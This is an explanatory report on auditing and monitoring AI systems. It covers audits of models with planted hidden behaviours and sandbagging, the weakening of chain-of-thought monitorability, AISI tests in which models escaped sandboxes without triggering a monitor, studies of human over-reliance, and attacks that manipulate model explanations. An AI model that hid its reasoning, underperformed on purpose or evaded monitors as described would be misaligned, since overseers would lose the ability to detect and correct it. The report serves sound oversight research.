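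The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model from Anthropic. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in most tests it had one additional tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. This criterion is generous, since a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten guesses was correct. The researchers repeated every audit 16 times.

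| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of automated behaviour tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and activations altered to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and answers whose opening words the auditor's software had chosen | 51.6% |
| Conversation and user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Conversation and free continuations of raw text | 58.0% |

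The last three tools take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned not to reveal its hidden behaviour, and do not look inside it. A helper model supplies many different prompts to do this. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When prompted to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked there, and the auditor then checked how it treated them. With this tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the method used to implant it. None of the tools that examine activations helped in this case.

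Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model. They did help with one model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. Using conversation alone, the auditor found the bias in one of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder's features, the auditor found it in eight, because features related to AI governance led the auditor to ask about AI policy. With other tools, the auditor found it in 14 or 15.

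Sometimes the autoencoder displayed the right clue and the auditor failed to use it. On the model that cheated at programming tasks, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. Part of the poor result is therefore due to the auditor, and a more capable one might do better. But a human engineer facing a long list of loosely relevant features would have a similar problem.

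How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training in secrecy. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The lower figure is more relevant to security, because someone who plants a hidden behaviour can choose how to train it in.

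It may still be too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its internal workings, and that a behaviour acquired more gradually could be harder to find. However, such readable changes help a buyer who has both the original model and the version adapted for them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent that compared activations before and after such training inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions.

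In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. This behaviour is a particular concern for an organisation that relies on tests to decide whether a model may control equipment. The success of outside tools in AuditBench therefore does not justify giving up access to the internals.

### Reading the model's reasoning

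Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. These steps can help the model reach its answer or action, unlike the one-sentence reasons that Liu and Zou collected from text classifiers. A model that cannot solve a problem without writing out steps has to put at least some of the solution into the text, where a monitor can read it. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI agent review the actions and reasoning of another.

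*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. It describes the leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable, meaning that a monitor can usually recognise misconduct from what they write.

Researchers from several AI companies and AISI warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model's written reasoning was an imperfect source of information and might be a fragile one. Developers could lose it if models become able to do more of their thinking without writing it down, or to control what they write.

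The second danger still looked small in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. OpenAI considered this good news. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell with more training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning.

Two months later AISI published a more pessimistic assessment, *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government and elsewhere. Taylor wrote in a summary of the findings that much of today's oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode without effective intervention. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some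 of them faster than AISI had expected.

The most striking change is in how much models can reason without writing anything down. AISI gave models mathematical problems and did not let them write down any working. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, but rough estimates alone can't explain a nearly sevenfold increase. Planning a harmful action may well take less thought than a 40-minute mathematical problem. If so, a model could plan one without writing down any of the plan.

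In AISI's tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not measure how often a model would hide something without being told to.

A monitor that cannot see a model's reasoning can judge only its actions. In another AISI test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

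AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to attempt an escape in 64 per cent of all runs. If the refusal rate was the same in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, escaped unnoticed in 32 per cent of its attempts. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A strong sandbox therefore makes escape harder and attempts easier to detect.

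### Why models are becoming harder to read

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the two kinds of loss to different stages of development. Ability without written reasoning improves mainly as the first stage of training improves, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a vast amount of text. Developers measure success at this stage by perplexity:

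$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower values are better, and lowering them is the whole purpose of this stage. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to work without writing.

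Developers cannot easily avoid this side effect, because it comes from the same progress that makes the model more useful. Some architectural changes have a similar effect. For example, draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so allows more computation before each token.

OpenAI found that control over written reasoning can also increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and with training on text written by other models. This fits poorly with the company's finding in March that further training reduced control. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, and the earlier result is no longer a good reason for confidence. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become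 harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

OpenAI had already found such a decline in a finished model. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety test results. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misconduct than the reasoning of earlier models. Examination before release revealed this loss of visibility but did not reverse it, and a buyer should read such results as a limit on what later monitoring can achieve.

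It may be possible to recover some of the loss through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an additional stage that rewards a model when its reasoning $C$ is informative about its output $Y$. They measure this by the mutual information

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning and $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is zero if the reasoning says nothing about what the model will do. No monitor takes part in this training, which matters because a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to deceive it.

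The method made the reasoning more informative in three models where other training had degraded it. In models without such damage, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers. It does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because reasoning that only states the answer in advance would also have high mutual information, even if it left out why the model chose it. That may be enough for a monitor that has to stop a dangerous action, but an investigator looking for a planted aim needs to know the reason.

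If language models are not built to be interpretable from the start, the alternative is to rely more on activations. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this on models that replace written steps with internal states no person can read. They tried to detect whether a model had relied on a hint when it answered mathematical and other questions. Success depended more on the type of task and on the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

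Detecting a hint is much easier than detecting a concealed aim, so this evidence only modestly supports using activations as a replacement. Operators without access to the model's internals would also have to rely on their suppliers to do the monitoring.

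## Do explanations help the people who have to act on them?

A probe or a heatmap can raise a suspicion, but a person often has to decide what to do about it. The main danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes over-reliance from trust. Trust is a willingness to rely on a system. Over-reliance is behaviour, and it can also come from simple error or a wish to avoid responsibility. Researchers can therefore measure it only by showing people wrong outputs and counting how many they accept:

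$$\text{over-reliance}=P(\text{person accepts the output}\mid\text{the output is wrong})$$

The share of a model's mistakes that people catch matters more for security than overall accuracy, because a successful attack usually makes the model produce a wrong output. The husky and wolf experiment recorded whether students trusted a model but did not test whether they would catch its next mistake.

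### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

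Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. The researchers used a standard model for three of the six and deliberately biased models for the other three, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see heatmaps of the X-ray areas behind the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

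| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heatmaps may have offset some of the harm from the models' bias or added slightly to it, but they almost certainly did not offset all of it.

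Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician would have had to notice this, recognise bone density as a sign of age and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. The study mainly measured diagnostic accuracy, which cannot show whether some clinicians felt uneasy about the model but followed it anyway.

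Evidence from other medical studies is weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction and 88.5 per cent with both a prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

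*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but the AI's advice in the experiment was always correct. Anything that persuaded participants to follow the advice would have improved their results, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

### Clear models and large mistakes

A heatmap may be unfaithful, which could explain why it fails to help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats using a simple formula's predictions. Some also saw how the formula worked. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight.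 Everyone saw the same facts about each flat and, for nearly every flat, the same prediction.

The formula did not account for whether the number of bathrooms made sense for the flat. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the formula could have worked out that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, but they corrected the inflated price less than people who did not see it. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

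These people had not misunderstood the model, since those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. Their stated confidence was a poor guide to their behaviour in the first experiment. They reported more confidence in the model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version, but followed it no more closely on ordinary flats.

In the third experiment, participants priced all 12 flats before they heard about the model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured the revision by the "weight of advice":

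$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. More importantly, people who saw a formula were no longer worse at correcting its large mistakes.

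In the fourth experiment, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the flat. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. Every warning in the experiment was justified, but a detector of rare attacks would mostly raise false alarms, and people might learn to ignore it.

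### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it, though not always consciously. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

$$p\,B>c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the output is wrong, $B$ is the benefit of catching the error and $c$ is the cost of checking. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

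Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could prove the error.

The highlighted path measurably reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), which took a lot of effort to solve alone, but not in small and medium ones. When the AI described the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with a highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation.

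In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results show that over-reliance is not inevitable, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. Participants could compare the path with the maze and knew that it must not cross a wall. A heatmap gives a clinician no comparable way to check whether a patient has pneumonia. The blue path was even more favourable, because the software had to locate the error before marking it and could therefore have rejected the answer itself.

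Errors were also common in the mazes, at one in five. If only ten outputs in a million are wrong, as in the earlier example of rare attacks, $p$ is 20,000 times smaller, and the benefit of catching an error would have to be 20,000 times greater to justify the same effort.

### Security analysts

Analysts in a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's computers for attacks, often receive more alerts than they can examine closely. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few experiments have tested how different trust signals affect analysts' decisions. Two recent experiments did measure decisions, but only one gives separate results for cases where the AI was wrong.

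In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to review 20 alerts about possible attacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six, and its stated confidence did not predict which ones it got right. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the input. A third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. Everyone decided once before using the assigned interface and again afterwards.

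| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Adopted the AI's correct answer after a wrong one of their own | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The explanations made people more accurate overall but less able to reject the AI's wrong verdicts. Both were possible because the AI was right 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot group scored hardly better than they would have by agreeing with every verdict.

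Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$A=(1-e)\,A_{\text{right}}+e\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $e$ is the AI's error rate, and $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises $A_{\text{right}}$ from 80 to 95 per cent but lowers $A_{\text{wrong}}$ from 50 to 10 per cent. If the AI is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, overall accuracy falls from 71 to 69.5 per cent. If it is wrong in only 1 per cent, overall accuracy rises from about 80 to 94 per cent, although people now miss nine errors in ten. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would install the tool and become easier to attack.

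User ratings would have been just as misleading in the drone experiment. Participants rated the chatbot slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two almost equally. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the AI's advice easier to accept and the uncertainty easier to overlook. The participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not necessarily drone operators, and they reviewed the alerts after the event.

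*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four explanation styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person classified four alerts with each style.

| | Confidence display | Short written reason | Counterfactual | Confidence display with optional reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
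| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The counterfactuals let people test the AI's logic by changing conditions, but they took the most time and effort. The written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, which fits the chatbot result. No group worked without explanations, and Rajhans does not report separately how people responded to wrong recommendations. Rajhans calls the last row "trust calibration", but a questionnaire about trust cannot show whether people trusted the AI when they should have. The study is small, and Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

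### Drivers, pilots and control rooms

Drivers have much less time than analysts. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 people in a simulated car that could steer and brake but still needed the driver's supervision. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The car gave no alarm.

A quarter of the drivers had a plain windscreen. The others saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line showing its planned path, or both. When the car failed, a box was missing or the green line ran into the hazard. The drivers could check the display against the road, but they had only about ten seconds and often had to notice that a box was missing.

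Compared with the plain windscreen, the green line raised trust by 15.5 points and the combined display raised it by 20.8, on a scale where ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Neither significantly raised drivers' reported awareness of the situation, but the boxes alone did, by 0.61 points on a scale up to 7. Drivers who saw only the boxes also reported awareness 0.45 points higher than those who saw the combined display, which gave more information.

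Drivers took over successfully in about 85 per cent of the recorded cases, and none of the three displays had a significant direct effect on that rate. A further analysis linked all three displays to greater awareness, and greater awareness to more successful takeovers. This indirect link is tentative because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome. With only 12 people per display, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

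There is even less evidence on other operators. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) cites research on pilots' views of AI in the cockpit and complex decision support, but those views cannot show whether a pilot would notice a manipulated output. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines well-written but wrong explanations in energy grid operation. It assumes that these explanations would mislead operators and acknowledges that it did not test this on operators.

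### Designing for a person who has to notice

The maze experiments suggest that an explanation is most useful when a person can check it against something other than the model. In network security, this could be the original log entry or a record from another system. The explanation also has to make sense to the person checking it. Bhusal and colleagues consulted security experts, who found that current explanation methods did not fit well enough with expert knowledge.

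*ContextBuddy* (2025) presents evidence for and against each type of network attack without recommending a verdict, which people might adopt too readily. But evidence from a compromised model may be misleading too, so the analyst still needs access to the original data.

Another approach is to make people form their own opinion first, as in the third flat-price experiment. This is a kind of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct outputs. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one. Forming an opinion first doesn't always prevent mistakes either, since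 the drone reviewers also decided once before using their interface and then abandoned many correct answers.

Showing the AI's confidence takes less effort. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that this helped people follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, though they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing confidence offers little protection against an attack that makes the model confidently wrong, as happened with the altered elephant photograph.

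Training probably matters as well, but these experiments do not isolate its effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues let participants practise on mazes that included wrong AI answers and told them immediately whether they were right. Wang and colleagues had every driver experience a failure during practice. Participants in both experiments therefore knew what an error looked like, whereas an operator may work for years without seeing an attack. Adebayo and colleagues found that a general warning about shortcuts is often not enough.

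Operators can use only those measures that fit in the time they have. Rajhans's counterfactuals took about 21 seconds per alert, twice the time available to the simulated drivers for responding to a hazard. Any detailed check for a driver has to be automatic or happen before the journey. An analyst may have several minutes per alert if there are few enough alerts.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes how researchers embedded in a security operations centre tried to save analysts time. Analysts repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems for each alert, so the researchers built an AI assistant to collect the evidence and draft the report, while the analysts kept the final decision. Before the analysts used the assistant, the researchers briefed them on its limits and data sources and told them to treat its output as support for their own judgement. Experienced analysts then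 used it voluntarily for four months. Because they chose when to use it, comparing cases with and without the assistant could not reliably show whether it helped them catch more attacks.

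## Can explanations mislead the defender or help the attacker?

The people in the flat-price experiments saw the model's real formula and still overlooked its large mistakes. Users of post-hoc explanations may also be given a wrong description of the model, even when no attacker is involved.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by computing them for a trained image classifier, replacing its weights with random numbers and computing them again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that showed what the original network had learned should change drastically. The researchers randomised the largest network's weights in 17 steps, starting nearest the output, and compared the heatmaps along the way.

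Randomising the network's weights changed the heatmaps from simple gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the activations of one of the network's last layers. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even with every weight randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which Casper and colleagues later used for comparison in their search for backdoor triggers. An engineer may find such a heatmap convincing because it outlines the object, but the outline would appear whatever the network had learned.

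In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of them but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Integrated gradients, the more elaborate method that failed to separate harmless from altered images in Bhusal and colleagues' tests, gave a mixed result. After several steps of randomisation, a bird was still visible in the heatmap of its photograph. But many scores had changed sign, and their ranking no longer correlated with the original one. The bird remains visible because the method roughly multiplies each pixel's value $x_i$ by the gradient:

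$$\phi_i\approx x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

If the background of a picture is black, $x_i$ is zero there, so the score is zero whatever the gradient. The heatmap therefore traces the object's shape even when the gradients are random.

An explanation method that fails these tests cannot help anyone debug a model, because it produces nearly the same explanation for a sound model and a ruined one. Passing the tests does not prove that a method is accurate, since its output could depend strongly on the model's weights and still identify the wrong features as important.

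Even a method's failure may depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label and passed. Someone choosing a method for road signs should run the test on road signs, with a network trained for that task.

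### One attribution, opposite behaviours

Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call this property completeness and prove that it has a drawback. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, for any model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

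Suppose three models each estimate the risk that a pump will fail, using only its temperature. The pump is at 60 °C and the baseline is 20 °C. Because temperature is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's estimated risk at 60 °C minus its estimated risk at 20 °C.

| | Risk at 20 °C | Risk at 59 °C | Risk at 60 °C | Risk at 61 °C | Attribution at 60 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
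| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Models A and B both have an attribution of zero, although a one-degree change in temperature has no effect on A's output and a large effect on B's. Model C has the largest attribution, but small temperature changes do not affect its output. An engineer who took zero to mean "the model does not react to temperature" would be wrong about B.

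Bilodeau and colleagues show that such cases are always possible under two conditions. The baseline must include at least one value outside the range of changes the analyst cares about, and the models under consideration must include functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second condition. Under these conditions, any attribution can occur with any model behaviour near the input.

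It follows that an analyst who relies only on the attribution cannot reliably tell whether a model reacts to a feature. Let sensitivity be the share of reacting models that the analyst is guaranteed to recognise, and specificity the share of non-reacting models that the analyst is guaranteed to clear. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

If an analyst is guaranteed to recognise 90 per cent of the models that react, the analyst can be guaranteed to clear at most 10 per cent of the models that don't. Answering "it reacts" at random 90 per cent of the time would do equally well.

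This result covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the models that engineers train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of very simple formulas, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction of the effect at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method they tried was about as good as guessing, but they treated single pixels as features, so these results are weak evidence about attributions for a whole sticker.

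The theorem undermines a common way of reading attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it does not rule out attribution-based detectors, which can work even with unfaithful attributions.

Their remedy is to change the feature many times and run the model each time, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag and Jacobs and colleagues did with the VPN recordings. This takes more computation than reading a heatmap and requires knowing which feature to change, though attributions are still useful for finding candidates.

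### When someone manipulates the explanation

An opponent can produce such errors on purpose. Noppel and Wressnegger sort manipulations by what happens to the output and to the explanation.

| Output | Explanation | Who is misled |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Kept | A detector that looks for unusual explanations |
| Kept | Changed | An auditor or clinician who acts on the explanation |
| Changed | Changed | Anyone who checks whether the explanation supports the output |

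The middle case could cause harm even though the output is still right. Pachl, Langer and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical example in *A View on Vulnerabilites*. An attacker leaves an AI's cancer diagnosis unchanged but shifts the highlighted region of the scan, so the radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place.

Attackers can manipulate an explanation through the input, the model or the whole system, including the software that computes the explanation. Pachl and colleagues reviewed work up to March 2024, and most of the attacks they covered required knowledge of the model's architecture and weights and of the explanation method. The likely attackers are therefore insiders, suppliers and anyone targeting a model whose weights are public. Keeping the weights secret gives a carmaker some protection against outsiders, but none against the company that trained the model for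 it. Liu and Zou's results were weaker against backdoors that also targeted the stated reasons, which suggests that attackers can manipulate those too.

### Measuring stability

If a change too small to notice can alter an explanation completely, nobody should rely on that explanation in a dispute over an accident. A common definition of robustness therefore limits how far the explanation may move. For an input $x$, it requires that

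$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le e\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }\lVert x-x'\rVert\le d\text{ and }F(x')=F(x)$$

Here $h$ is the explanation and $F$ is the class that the model chooses. The explanation can change by at most $e$ for any input that is within distance $d$ of the original and gets the same class. The definition excludes inputs that get a different class because "why is this a stop sign?" and "why is this a speed limit?" are different questions and may need different answers.

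One way to obtain such a limit is to show that the explanation never changes faster than a fixed rate. If it does not, there is a number $K$, called a Lipschitz constant, for which

$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\le K\,d$$

so $e=Kd$. With $K=2$ and $d=0.1$, the explanation can move by at most 0.2.

Whether 0.2 is small depends on the units. In the road-sign example of the first section, the sticker's share was 0.83 of the total and the shape's was 0.17. If the distance between two explanations is the sum of the absolute differences in these shares, a movement of 0.2 can transfer at most 0.1 from one feature to the other. The sticker would still have at least 0.73, compared with at most 0.27 for the shape. With $K=20$, the limit would be 2, which is the largest possible distance between two such explanations, so the guarantee would not rule out any change.

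An explanation method can easily be stable but useless, for example if it produces a blank heatmap for every input. A robustness score therefore needs an accompanying test of faithfulness, such as erasing the highest-ranked features and measuring how much the model's output changes.

Stable explanations can help an attacker who wants to change the model's output but keep the explanation, because they barely react to changes in the input. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that every robustness definition in their survey has this effect. Requiring the explanation to change noticeably whenever the predicted class changes would instead help an attacker who wants to change both. Smoothing an explanation may also remove the instability that some detectors look for. An operator therefore has to decide which attack matters most before choosing a defence, and may need one explanation for the automatic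 detector and another for the human reader.

### Smoothing and curvature

The stability of gradient-based explanations depends on the model's curvature. A gradient is the slope of the model's output, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. If the curvature never exceeds $\kappa$ along a path of length $L$ between two inputs, the gradient can change by at most $\kappa L$ between them, so $\kappa$ serves as $K$. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) proves a limit of this kind for nearby inputs in the same class.

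Many networks have sharp bends because of the function they apply inside each neuron. This function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A smooth substitute is the softplus function:

$$s_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

A large $\beta$ makes softplus almost identical to ReLU, and a small $\beta$ makes the bend gentler. Softplus's slope never changes faster than $\beta/4$, whereas ReLU's slope changes sharply even for a tiny step across zero.

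| Function | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at +0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.462 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.050 |

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the distance an explanation can move has a limit proportional to $\beta$, so halving $\beta$ halves this limit. They used this to repair explanations by replacing ReLU with softplus when computing a heatmap and lowering $\beta$. The heatmaps of manipulated images then became similar again to those of the original images.

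An older method, SmoothGrad, gave comparable protection. It averages the heatmaps from many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and has to run the network separately for each copy. Smoothing the network takes a single run, which matters if a vehicle has to compute the explanation on board.

The price is some faithfulness. The softplus version is a slightly different network from the one that makes the decision, and the difference grows as $\beta$ falls. A developer can avoid this by training and using a smooth network from the start. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) explains why simply choosing a small $\beta$ does not work. Softplus outputs $\ln 2/\beta$ when its input is zero, and this error accumulates from layer to layer. After $n$ layers it is

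$$\frac{\ln(n+1)}{\beta}$$

which is 2.4 for ten layers with $\beta=1$, and 24 with $\beta=0.1$. The paper's solution is to subtract $\ln 2/\beta$ in every layer, so that zero stays zero, and to let training adjust $\beta$ with a penalty for high values. Other training methods penalise the curvature directly, but computing it exactly for a large network is expensive.

### Guarantees and their limits

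A few methods certify an individual explanation by calculating a distance within which changes to the input provably cannot alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. One such method relies on a ReLU network being made up of many linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece, so a simple gradient explanation stays exactly the same until the input crosses into another piece. The certified distance therefore cannot extend beyond the piece, and the guarantee does not apply to other kinds of explanation.

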